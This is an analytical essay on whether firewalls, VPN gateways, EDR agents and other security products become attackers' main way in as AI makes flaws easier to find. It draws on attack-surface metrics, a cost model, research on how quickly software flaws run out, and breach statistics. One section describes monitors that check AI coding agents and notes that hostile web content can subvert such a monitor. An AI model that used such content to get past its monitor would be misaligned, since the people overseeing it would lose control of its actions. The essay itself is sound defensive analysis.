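# Whether security products become the main way in for attackers as AI finds more flaws

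## What security products are and what the question asks

A security product is software or hardware whose main purpose is to protect other systems. Examples include firewalls, VPN gateways, the protective agents on office laptops and the scanners that look for missing patches. These products have software flaws of their own, and some attackers now get in through them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security considerations for edge devices (ITSM.80.101)*, written with agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, calls attacks on devices at the border of a network "a tactic of choice" for many attackers, including state-sponsored ones.

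Finding such mistakes used to take scarce human skill, and AI is making it easier. Microsoft's monthly patches fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in November 2026, against fewer than 100 in March, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which draws on the trade outlet Dark Reading. Those numbers cover Microsoft's software in general, and they don't show whether attackers or defenders gain, since attackers can't use a fixed flaw on machines where the patch is installed. But if flaws in security products are found at anything like this pace, the products could become attackers' main way in, and some might do more harm than good. The same concern applies to the newer programs that watch AI agents.

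### What each product does, and with what access

*Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a firewall as a device or program that controls traffic between networks, or between single machines, with different levels of protection. The owner's policy lists the traffic to allow, and the firewall should drop the rest. The simplest firewalls check only the addresses and similar labels on each packet of data. Attacks have moved into the content that applications exchange, so many firewalls now inspect that content too. A firewall must therefore sit in the path of the traffic and be able to read and block it.

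A VPN gateway lets remote staff into an internal network over an encrypted connection. It has to respond to anyone on the internet who tries to connect, because it cannot tell staff from strangers until they log in. It also needs a way to check logins, often a link to the organisation's central directory of accounts, and permission to connect users to the internal network once they have logged in.

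Firewalls and VPN gateways are usually edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Routers are edge devices too, but they aren't security products because they mainly direct traffic. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also counts load balancers, switches and wireless access points as edge devices, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Published figures often count edge devices rather than security products, so those figures include routers but exclude all security products that run on the laptops and servers inside the network.

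Endpoint detection and response (EDR) puts an agent on each computer that records activity and can block it or isolate the computer. NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026), a set of requirements that laboratories use to evaluate these products for the US government, gives a sense of the minimum. The system must collect logins, new processes, the code libraries that processes load and the names of new files. An analyst must be able to kill a running process, and to cut a machine off from the network or quarantine a file on it. Organisations without their own analysts can buy managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside firm watches the alerts around the clock and responds to them, which gives that firm the same powers.

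On Windows, EDR agents have usually run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code can access the whole machine. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security products use kernel drivers because they see activity across the system, can load early enough in startup to catch malware that hides there, and can be faster. They are also hard to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights. Watkiss's *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* describes five kernel drivers in the agent that the security company Sophos was shipping in 2024. Two intercept file and process activity, two intercept network traffic, and one loads at startup because Windows requires it of any product that registers as an antivirus.

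The need for kernel code may be shrinking. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released an interface that lets security products monitor and block files and processes from outside the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight products due to adopt it between late 2026 and the middle of 2027. One is from CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor. Its technology chief describes the interface as a way to "augment" the company's kernel-level protection, which suggests that CrowdStrike doesn't plan to leave the kernel soon.

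A management server is the central system that configures and commands many security devices or agents. In an EDR system, analysts log in to this server, and it sends commands to the agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends central management to guard against poor configuration, since staff can then manage all their security devices "from one point of control". An intruder who takes over the server can also control those devices from it.

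A vulnerability scanner checks machines for missing patches and known flaws. It can probe them from outside with no special rights, but a thorough scan logs in to each machine and checks what software is installed. The scanner may therefore store working credentials for much of the network.

The newest kind of security product is the AI monitor, a model or program that reads what an AI agent does and can flag or block it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one. By default, the agent used to ask its user before running commands or changing files, but after repeated requests people stopped paying attention to what they approved, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In auto mode, a second model decides instead of the user. According to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), this model reviews the conversation before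 each action and blocks actions that go beyond the task, touch infrastructure it doesn't recognise as trusted, or seem to come from hostile content. Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for four of its subscription plans in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Some monitors only raise an alarm. OpenAI ran one for five months over tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and that staff reviewed the alerts afterwards. Both alarm-only and blocking monitors have to see the agent's work, including any source code and secrets in it, and a blocking monitor also needs the power to stop that work. Neither needs to run in the kernel. A related product, the AI gateway, could expose more if compromised, because it passes traffic between applications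 or agents and AI models, and often holds their access keys as well as running checks.

### Why the work itself creates exposure

A product that looks for malicious files has to open them. Interpreting structured data, which programmers call parsing, is a common source of serious mistakes, and here the attacker chooses the data. One of the Sophos drivers that Watkiss describes parses web traffic inside the kernel, and much of that traffic comes from strangers. Microsoft moved font parsing out of the Windows kernel, and in 2024 it advised security vendors to keep only minimal sensors in the kernel and parse their own content elsewhere. AI monitors have the same problem. Auto mode also inspects files, command results and web pages before they reach the agent (InfoQ, 2026), and a carefully worded web page can subvert a language model much as a malformed file can subvert an older scanner.

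A mistake in a security product can do more damage because the product runs with high privileges. In July 2024, a faulty update caused CrowdStrike's kernel driver to read memory it should not have accessed. An ordinary program would have crashed alone and restarted, but the driver crashed the operating system on millions of machines, with no attacker involved. A flaw that allows remote code execution is worse, because it lets an attacker run their own program on a machine over the network. In a security product, that program may inherit the product's privileges.

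Security products also add to an organisation's attack surface, which is all the points at which an outsider can try to enter or influence a system. Most edge devices have public addresses, so anyone can find them and try to break in. Endpoint agents are harder to reach from outside, but they run on nearly every computer, so a single flaw is present on all of them. CISA, as quoted by the security training organisation SANS, attributes the appeal of edge devices to their "extensive reach into an organization's network and integrations with identity management systems". An attacker who controls the VPN gateway may be able to collect the passwords of everyone who logs in through it, and other machines may accept traffic from the gateway as legitimate.

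Finally, many edge devices cannot run the tools used to detect intruders on other computers. TrendAI, a security vendor, says that their stripped-down operating systems cannot fit an EDR agent and keep limited logs, and that some hold their files only in memory, so a restart wipes the evidence. Owners also put off patching because it means downtime. TrendAI sells remedies for these problems, but Google's threat analysts agree on the main point. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) call the lack of EDR on most edge devices a blind spot, and think their count of zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch is public) in such devices is probably too low as a result. This problem mostly affects sealed appliances, because an endpoint agent runs on an ordinary computer, where other software can at least in principle monitor it.

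### Flaws, passwords and configurations

Initial access is an attacker's first entry into a network. An attacker may get in through a security product by using a software flaw, a stolen or weak password, or a bad configuration.

A software flaw lets an attacker do something that the maker never intended. It may be a zero-day, which has no patch yet, or the maker may have published a patch that the owner hasn't installed. Old equipment may never get a patch. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) warns that state attackers enter newer systems through firewalls and VPN gateways that their makers no longer support. CISA also keeps the KEV catalogue, one of the main public records of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

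If a password is stolen or weak, an attacker can log in even though the product is working as designed. Some makers still ship devices with default passwords, a practice the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security criticizes. A bad configuration, such as an administration page exposed to the open internet, is the owner's or installer's error.

These causes combine. According to the same Canadian guidance, Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, got into a Fortinet firewall through a known flaw that its owner had not patched. On the device, the group found an improperly stored domain administrator's account, which had control over the organisation's Windows network. A patch would have kept the group out, and even without one, storing the account properly would have left much less to take.

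When AI gets better at finding vulnerabilities, it directly helps attackers only with break-ins that exploit software flaws. AI may well also help them write phishing emails or sweep the internet for open administration pages, but those are separate abilities that tests of flaw-finding don't measure. The effect on total break-ins therefore depends heavily on what share begin with a flaw. For example, if 40 of 100 break-ins through VPN gateways began with a flaw and 60 with a password (the numbers are invented), doubling the flaw cases would raise the total to 140, not 200. Flaw cases might not double, because vendors can use the same tools. Charrier and colleagues expect AI to speed up attackers' search for flaws and also to help vendors fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

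### Share, rate and net effect

Someone who calls security products a liability may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Share: security products are the largest single entry point for attackers.
2. Rate: owning a given product raises an organisation's risk of a breach.
3. Net effect: owning the product is worse than the alternative.

People slide from one to another easily, and evidence for one can be nearly worthless for the next.

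The share of attacks that come through security products depends heavily on which attacks are counted in the total. TrendAI, drawing on Verizon's 2025 breach report, writes that edge devices went from 3% to 22% of breaches that began with the exploitation of a vulnerability. Elsewhere the same article calls the 22% a share of "incidents", which is a much bigger claim. If exploitation started a fifth of all breaches, for example, 22% of that fifth would be between 4% and 5% of all breaches. AI models that find flaws in firewalls also find them in browsers, web servers and office software, so security products will become the main way in only if break-ins through them grow faster than break-ins by every other route.

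Interpreting a breach rate requires a comparison group. The usual measure is the relative risk, which is the rate of an event in one group divided by its rate in the comparison group. If 2% of the owners of an appliance suffer a breach in a year, and 1% of similar organisations without it do, the relative risk is 2. But the two groups may not be similar enough, because owners may be larger, richer or slower to replace old equipment. Any of these differences could raise the relative risk above 1 even if no attacker touched the appliance.

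The net effect is what matters to a buyer, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. Suppose 10,000 organisations all have a VPN gateway, 100 of them suffer a break-in during a year, and 60 of those break-ins come through the gateway. The share is 60%, but no rate exists because every organisation has a gateway. Assume also that every break-in costs about the same. If the organisations would have suffered 300 break-ins by exposing their office machines directly to the internet, the gateway has reduced their losses. But if they could have used another form of remote access and suffered only 50, the gateway is a net liability, a product that adds more expected loss than it prevents compared with a stated alternative. The gateway and its record are the same in both cases, so any judgement of its net effect has to name the alternative.

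These claims call for different kinds of evidence. A simple model of expected loss shows when a product counts as a net liability. Counts of breaches and exploited vulnerabilities help estimate the share of break-ins that start with security products, as far as investigators can tell what happened. Insurers' records come closest to giving a rate, because insurers know which customers own which appliances and which of them file claims. Case reports on firewalls and VPN gateways can show how much access one flaw gave and how many victims it reached, but they leave out the devices that nobody broke into. Reports on endpoint agents, management servers and scanners do the same for products deeper in the network. Tests in which AI models search security products for flaws measure how easy discovery has become. Field reports of AI-assisted attacks, together with data on patching, help show whether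 easier discovery leads to break-ins before owners can react. Judging the net effect also requires studies of how much protection the products give. For AI monitors, the evidence comes largely from experiments and developers' own accounts, and it has to cover both the harmful actions a monitor catches and the new openings it gives an attacker.

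## The theory of when a defence adds more risk than it removes

A security product closes some ways into a network and opens others. The new ones are easier to count, and security researchers have a formal measure for them.

### Measuring the attack surface

Manadhata and Wing published the best-known attack surface metric in 2011. They list the points where data enters or leaves a system, the channels it travels over, and the data items the system cannot trust. They divide the damage an attacker could do with each item by the effort needed to use it, then add up the ratios within each of the three groups. As an invented example, suppose an attacker could do 10 units of damage through a VPN gateway's login page. Anyone on the internet can reach the page, so the effort is 1 and the page adds 10 to its group's total. An administration page that allows the same damage but requires an administrator's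 account, at an effort of 10, adds only 1.

Security products score badly on this measure. Their high privileges raise the potential damage, and many must accept data from untrusted sources, which lowers the effort an attack takes. Uninstalling one nearly always shrinks the measured attack surface.

Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others*, object that a smaller attack surface isn't always safer. They note that a protection built into an operating system may enlarge the surface and still make the system more secure, but they make this point in passing and don't test it. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, apply it to the removal of security software. The logic seems right, because Manadhata and Wing's formula has no term for the attacks that a product stops. Their metric is better suited to comparing two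 products that do the same job, and even then the count is likely to be incomplete. Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021), in *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, reviewed 1,444 published vulnerability reports and weakness descriptions and found 254 kinds of attack-surface component that earlier work had missed.

Nayak and colleagues measured something closer to real danger, the "exercised" attack surface, which is the number of different vulnerabilities that attackers try to use against a machine in a month. They computed it from four years of reports from 6.3 million machines running Symantec's security software. Attackers had used only about 15% of the disclosed flaws in Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader. The number of exploited flaws in a product was also a poor guide to how widely attackers targeted it. Internet Explorer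 8 and Adobe Reader 9 each had 29 exploited flaws, but attackers targeted Reader on 24% of the machines that had it and Internet Explorer on 0.04%.

Reader's next version added a sandbox, which confines malicious code so that it can't easily reach the rest of the machine. The exercised surface fell about a thousandfold, and Nayak and colleagues think the sandbox was probably the reason. Here, added protective code coincided with far fewer attacks, but the study can't show whether separate security products have the same effect, because every machine in it ran one. Pendleton and colleagues add that attackers may later use parts of the surface they have so far ignored. AI makes that a practical worry, because the 15% reflects what attackers chose to exploit when each exploit took skilled human work.

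### One flaw, many victims

An attack surface describes one system and leaves out how many others share its flaws. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) examines that risk in the case of Microsoft, whose Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the US in 2002. It argues that if nearly all computers have the same vulnerabilities, an attack that works on one works on the rest, and a worm can spread without having to guess what it will find on the next machine. Buying identical spares doesn't help, because they fail in the same attack. The paper recommends running more than one kind of system, as farmers plant more than one crop. Its publisher, an industry association, wasn't neutral, because it had already warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft.

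The argument carries over to security products. A usable flaw in CrowdStrike's driver could expose as many machines as its faulty update crashed.

But a monoculture doesn't by itself raise the average customer's risk. Suppose a firewall has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a break-in through it. If the break-ins are independent, about 100 customers suffer one each year. If attackers find one flaw per century and use it on everybody, there are no break-ins for 99 years and 10,000 in the hundredth. The average is 100 a year either way, so a buyer who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer either pattern. But the second is much worse for insurers, for the firms that clean up after break-ins and for a country whose hospitals are all hit at once.

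Popularity can still hurt that buyer in another way, because a flaw in a common product gives an attacker more victims for the same research. Rare products have probably had some protection because attackers didn't think them worth the effort. Making flaws easier to find would weaken that protection, so switching to an obscure firewall may be a worse plan now than it was in 2003.

### When a product is worth having

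To compare what a product prevents with what it adds, we need four quantities:

- p, the yearly chance of a serious intrusion without the product
- b, the share of those intrusions that the product prevents
- q, the yearly chance that the product is itself the way in
- k, the cost of an intrusion through the product relative to an ordinary one

Without the product, the expected yearly loss is p, measured in ordinary intrusions. With it, the owner still suffers the intrusions it fails to stop, (1 − b) × p, and also those that come through it, which cost k × q. (Adding the two is an approximation that works while both are small.) The product is therefore worth having when

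b × p > k × q.

The numbers in the table below are all invented, and k is set to 1, so an intrusion through the product causes the same loss as any other.

| Case | p | b | q | Risk without the product | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap discovery | 10% | 40% | 1% | 10% | 6% + 1% = 7% |
| AI raises both risks | 15% | 40% | 5% | 15% | 9% + 5% = 14% |
| AI raises q further | 15% | 40% | 7% | 15% | 9% + 7% = 16% |

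In the middle case, the chance of a break-in through the product has grown fivefold, and the product still helps slightly. Once q passes 6%, it adds more risk than it removes. Tripling both p and q would not have changed the result, because the product is worth having as long as q/p stays below b/k, which is 0.4 here. The result therefore depends on whether AI raises the risk through security products faster than the risk through everything else.

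The other two quantities, k and b, also matter. An intruder who takes over a management server can reach far more than one who tricks a clerk into opening an attachment, so k may be well above 1 for some products. If k is 2 in the middle case, the risk with the product is 9% + 10%, equivalent to a 19% chance of an ordinary intrusion, so the product adds more risk than it removes. AI may also lower b by helping attackers get past the product without breaking into it. If b fell to 30% in the middle case and k stayed at 1, the risk with the product would be 15.5%, slightly higher than without it.

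The formula is crude in at least two ways. It leaves out the price of the product and the cost of outages like CrowdStrike's, both of which count against the product. It also treats every break-in through the product as an extra one. Some of those attackers would have found another way in without the product, so q overstates the harm to that extent.

The alternative to a VPN gateway is another means of remote access, so the comparison is between the values of (1 − b) × p + k × q for the two systems. Suppose the gateway has the middle case's numbers, which total 14%, and the alternative prevents just as much but is the way in only 2% of the time, for a total of 11%. The gateway is then better than no protection but a net liability compared with the alternative. Switching removes only three of the five percentage points of risk that the gateway adds, because the new system has flaws too.

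### Whether flaws run out

So far we have treated q simply as a number that AI raises. Whether it stays up depends partly on how many flaws are left. If a vendor fixes 150 serious flaws in a firewall that has 200, attackers have much less to find, but the same fixes hardly matter if the firewall has 20,000.

Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, suspected that software was closer to the second case. The paper compares disclosing a newly found flaw with keeping quiet about it. Disclosure, even with a patch, leads to attacks on everyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. Call the cost of those public attacks C_pub. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability r. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, before the flaw becomes public and the other attacks follow. Disclosure therefore reduces the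 expected loss only if

r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks cost a quarter as much as public ones (an invented figure), r has to exceed 80%.

Rescorla estimated r from the rate at which people find flaws. That rate should fall as fewer flaws remain. If it doesn't, the pool of flaws must be very large compared with the number already found, and an attacker is very unlikely to find any particular one. The data were 1,391 flaws in widely used software, mostly operating systems, from a US government index. Rescorla saw no reliable decline in the rate for four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. A curve fitted to all the flaws together did slope down, with a half-life that the paper gives as 2.5 years in one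 place and 3.5 in another, but this method exaggerates depletion because recently released programs cannot yet have old flaws. Rescorla concluded that the data were compatible with no depletion. The initial list included one firewall, Check Point's Firewall-1, but Rescorla dropped it because its release dates were unavailable.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested this with better data in *Milk or Wine*. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for putting security first, and traced each flaw through the source code to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the first version studied. Developers fixed 39 of those 87 during the first five versions, 33 during the next five and 15 during the last five, with each group of five covering about two and a half years. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical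 evidence of a decline, but it was slow, since the median lifetime of the original flaws was at least 2.6 years.

OpenBSD was a favourable place to look for depletion, and Ozment and Schechter picked it partly because a failure to find depletion there would have made it unlikely elsewhere. Finding it in OpenBSD tells us less about, say, a firewall whose maker has paid less attention to security. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 263 OpenBSD flaws found up to 2020 and 1,630 in the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, but developers were not necessarily writing safer code. Old code may well run low on flaws while each release brings in new ones, so the maker of a security product that keeps gaining features might never remove flaws much faster than it adds them.

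None of these researchers could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Falling counts could mean that flaws were running out or that searchers had lost interest, and steady counts could mean that people were searching harder for fewer remaining flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, give some reason to take this problem seriously. In 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, they found that the number of people committing fixes moved in proportion to the number of fixes. The tenfold rise in Microsoft's monthly fixes during 2026 is ambiguous for the same reason. It shows that someone searched much harder or much better, but it is compatible with either view of how many flaws remain.

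*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), analysed more than 200 zero-days held privately by attackers and the programs written to exploit them. The data ran from 2002 to 2016 and came from a provider the researchers did not name, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws stayed undisclosed for less than 18 months and another quarter for more than nine and a half years, as Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reports. The chance that someone else would find and publish a given flaw was about 5.7% a year.

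This is one collection from one source, and Ablon has cautioned that the results generalise only to similar data sets. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that the study measured only how often flaws became public. Measuring how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps it secret would take several private collections.

### If discovery becomes cheap for both sides

All of this work predates capable AI search, so it can only suggest what might happen when attackers and vendors both find flaws cheaply.

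Suppose Rescorla's pessimistic reading is right, and the pool of flaws is huge and people draw from it more or less at random. Then a vendor who fixes hundreds of flaws mostly removes ones that no attacker would have found, and attackers find others just as easily. In the formula, q rises and stays high, and an audit by a firewall maker such as Palo Alto Networks or Fortinet does little for its customers, however many fixes it produces. The audit may even hurt customers who are slow to patch, because attackers can learn from each fix where to look. Owners would do better to run fewer of these products or give them fewer privileges.

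If OpenBSD is the better guide, AI could do years of searching in months. In that case, q might rise sharply while attackers and defenders work through the old code, then settle below where it started. How far below would depend on how many flaws new releases introduce and whether vendors search those releases before shipping them.

Ablon and Bogart's figures suggest that a vendor's search would seldom find the particular flaws an attacker already holds. But I doubt the overlap will stay at 5.7% once flaws are easier to find, because more searching raises the chance that somebody finds any given flaw. The overlap may also grow because AI models differ less than people do. Ablon observed that each exploit developer has distinct skills and a distinct focus, whereas an attacker and a vendor may soon be running the same model over the same code.

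This overlap could matter more than the size of the pool. In a 2004 mailing-list thread also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a critic told Rescorla that different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that the extent of rediscovery was an open question. The paper allows that some flaws may be obvious enough for several people to find, while hardly anyone touches the large remainder. If attackers and vendors both find the obvious flaws, vendors can fix all of them even though the remainder is practically endless. Rescorla's own inequality then supports the opposite conclusion, because as r approaches 1, the condition for disclosure shrinks to C_priv > 0, which holds whenever secret attacks do any damage. Finding and fixing flaws becomes clearly worthwhile, provided that vendors search first and owners install the patches in time.

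But a vendor may fix every flaw that this year's model can find, and next year's model could then find flaws that nobody could find before. In that case, q would rise with each new generation of models and fall as vendors caught up, and its average over a few years would depend on whether vendors or attackers got each new model first.

The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to search one version of a product repeatedly, with the same model and budget, changing nothing between rounds except to repair the flaws found. If the number of new flaws drops towards zero, the model has found nearly all it can. A later search with a stronger model would show how many flaws the first model could not find. This method solves the older studies' problem of unmeasured effort, because a vendor can record how much computing each search used.

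Two independent searches of the same code also give a rough estimate of how many flaws it contains. Biologists use this method to count fish. They mark a first catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in a second. To use invented numbers again, if one team finds 50 flaws, another finds 40 and they share 20, the estimated total is 50 × 40 / 20, or 100. If they share only 2, it is 1,000. The method assumes that finding a flaw in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Two teams using similar models would tend to find the same flaws, so their estimate would be too low. Their overlap would still indicate how often a vendor would find what an attacker with the same tools finds.

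The flaws that attackers use are the best check on both methods. If attackers keep using zero-days in old code that a vendor has searched thoroughly with current models, the search is missing flaws that attackers find. If the zero-days come mostly from recent releases, or if attackers turn to flaws that already have patches, fixing has probably left fewer flaws in the old code.

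## Counts of breaches and exploited vulnerabilities

The formula in the last section depends on q, the yearly chance that attackers get in through the product itself. Breach statistics don't provide q because they leave out organisations that weren't broken into, but they can be used to test the simpler claim that security products are the most common way in. Some firms sort the break-ins they learn about by how each one began, and others list the vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

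### How break-ins begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has the biggest sample, with more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon, a US telecoms company, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers. A case counts as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data.

*M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating in 2025. The *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) covers the 2025 caseload of Rapid7, which sells vulnerability scanning and managed detection and response (MDR). Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports how ransomware attacks began, based on a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had all been hit in the previous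 year.

| Source | Exploited flaws | Stolen or guessed passwords | Deceptive emails, calls or messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 31% | 13% | 22% |
| Mandiant | 32% | 9% | 17% |
| Rapid7 | 25% | 49% | 5% |
| Sophos | 18% | 29% | 50% |

Some of these entries combine smaller categories. Verizon's figures exclude staff errors and insider misuse, and Mandiant's are shares of the investigations in which it could identify the entry point.

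Verizon's data and Sophos's survey also show opposite trends. In Verizon's data, exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31% in a year and overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 editions. In Sophos's survey, exploited flaws fell by 14 percentage points and lost the top place they had held for three years.

Verizon's figures make the change look larger than it was. The share of breaches that began with passwords fell from 22% to 13% partly because Verizon began to separately track pretexting, in which an attacker poses as someone like a help-desk worker to talk the victim into something. Without that change, the share would have been 16%. Passwords also matter a great deal after the first step, since attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of the breaches. Verizon also now collects more cases in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. When one group uses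 one flaw against hundreds of companies, the dataset may gain hundreds of exploitation cases at once, so part of exploitation's rise to 31% could come from the change in data collection.

AI is an unlikely cause of the rise. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the breaches happened before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Mandiant also doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. These counts are therefore a baseline from before AI-assisted discovery could have had much effect. If Verizon keeps to the same calendar, its 2027 edition will be the first to cover most of 2026.

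### Which products the attackers exploited

The table counts attacks through software flaws as exploitation, whether the flaw is in a firewall or an accounting system. The three vulnerabilities that Mandiant saw attackers use most in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. These are business applications that hold financial records and internal documents, not security products. Attackers used the flaws as zero-days on internet-facing servers. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before a patch existed, and Mandiant's colleagues at Google tracked six more afterwards. Exploits were the most common entry point Mandiant saw for the sixth year running, but that ranking doesn't show that attackers got in mostly through firewalls or VPN gateways.

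Sophos's data are more relevant to the question, because in 2026 the company reported for the first time where in the network ransomware attacks began. The breakdown covers the 47% of attacks that started with an exploited flaw, a stolen password or brute-force guessing. Of these, 38% began at exposed applications and systems, 30% at user devices, 21% at firewalls and 8% at VPNs. Firewalls and VPNs were therefore the starting point for about 14% of all the ransomware attacks in the survey (29% of 47%), and exposed applications and systems for about 18%. Half of all the attacks began with some kind of email.

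The 14% includes attackers who logged in with someone's password, so flaws in firewalls and VPNs must account for less than that. The figure also relies on what victims reported, and an IT manager may find it easier to tell that a colleague opened a malicious attachment than that someone exploited the firewall. Sophos's investigators found a broadly similar pattern in 661 cases they handled themselves. In 67% of those cases, the root cause involved identity, which mostly means accounts and logins rather than flaws.

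The survey also has a little evidence on k, the relative cost of an intrusion through the product. When attackers came in through a firewall flaw, 59% of ransom demands were for $1 million or more, compared with 48% across all attacks. Sophos attributes the difference to the access a firewall gives. Another possible explanation is that larger organisations are more likely to have the firewalls that attackers exploit. The figures are also for ransom demands, which may differ from what victims paid.

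### The 22% figure

The best-known statistic about edge devices is that their share rose from 3% to 22% in a single year, but accounts differ on what it is a share of. One TrendAI article describes it in two incompatible ways, and other writers have made worse errors.

The 22% figure comes from Verizon's 2025 edition, which covered 12,195 breaches between November 2023 and October 2024. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* quotes the original sentence, in which edge devices and VPNs are "a target on our exploitation of vulnerabilities action". So edge devices and VPNs were the target in 22% of the cases where attackers exploited a vulnerability. Crouse (2025), in *Verizon’s Data Breach Report Findings*, describes the figure the same way.

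Exploitation started 20% of all breaches in that edition, and 22% of those cases involved edge devices, which makes 4.4% of all breaches. The year before, exploitation must have started about 15% of breaches, since Verizon reported a rise of 34%. Edge devices accounted for 3% of those cases, or less than 0.5% of all breaches. Their share of all breaches therefore grew roughly tenfold, which is alarming, but it remained below 5%. Web applications were a more common target for exploitation, at 42%, according to DomainTools (2025), which contributed data to the report.

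Two common mistakes about the 22% figure make the problem look bigger or newer than it was. Eclypsium's *Verizon DBIR 2025 Key Stats* (2025) describes it as a share of all breaches, which makes it about five times too large. Machine Herald's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), an AI-written article, attributes it to the 2026 edition. A reader who trusts that might multiply 22% by the 2026 edition's 31% and get 7% of breaches, which mixes figures from two years.

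The 2026 edition uses a different measure, which sorts breaches by the assets that attackers affected. "Network" assets were involved in 5% of the breaches where Verizon knew the asset. Servers were involved in 84%, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The Network category includes firewalls and intrusion detection systems, but also routers, telephone equipment and broadband equipment. It covers assets affected at any stage of a breach, so the device may not have been the way in.

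That 5% was up from 1.5% the year before. Between editions, Verizon moved cases involving remote access from the Server category to the Network one. The 2025 edition had given the earlier figure as 0.3%, so Verizon probably recalculated it as 1.5% under the new rules. If so, the move explains the step from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the rise to 5% reflects a change in the breaches themselves or in which breaches Verizon heard about. Eclypsium (2026), which sells security for network devices and firmware, instead treats the move as part of the reason for the rise from 1.5% to 5%.

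The old 0.3% figure for network devices came from the asset chart in Verizon's 2025 edition, which also implied that exploited edge devices featured in about 4% of breaches. Both figures can be right only if Verizon counted most of the hacked gateways as servers, so anyone who looked up network devices in the chart would have wrongly concluded that attackers rarely compromised them.

A third measure in the 2026 edition is higher still. Attackers got in through a VPN in around 16% of System Intrusion cases, much the same as the year before. System Intrusion is Verizon's category for more complex attacks, which make up about 60% of breaches. If the cases with a recorded route are typical, VPNs were the way in for nearly a tenth of all breaches. Many of these attackers probably logged in with a stolen password.

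### Zero-days

Charrier and colleagues at Google, who count vulnerabilities rather than victims, tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Enterprise products accounted for 43 of the 90, the highest number so far, and 21 of those 43 were in security and networking products. Fourteen affected edge devices, and some of these are also among the 21. Operating systems for computers and phones had 39, more than any other type of product.

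Security and networking products thus accounted for 23% of the zero-days, far above their 5% in Verizon's asset chart. Part of the gap comes from who uses zero-days. In 2025, for the first time in Google's records, companies that sell spyware to governments used more of them than traditional state espionage groups did, and those companies mostly target phones and browsers. Criminal groups used nine, two of them in operations that led to ransomware. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups hit edge and security devices, but the absolute numbers are small. Chinese groups, the most active of the state-backed ones, used at least 10 zero-days, twice as many as in 2024 but fewer than the 12 in 2023.

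Counting flaws also distorts the comparison between products. An attacker may need to chain three or more vulnerabilities to break into a modern phone, and each one adds to the total for operating systems. A single flaw may be enough to break into a poorly built VPN gateway. A flaw that a spyware customer uses on one journalist's phone also counts the same as one that opens thousands of gateways. Operating systems therefore can lead Google's count even if attackers didn't break into more organisations through them.

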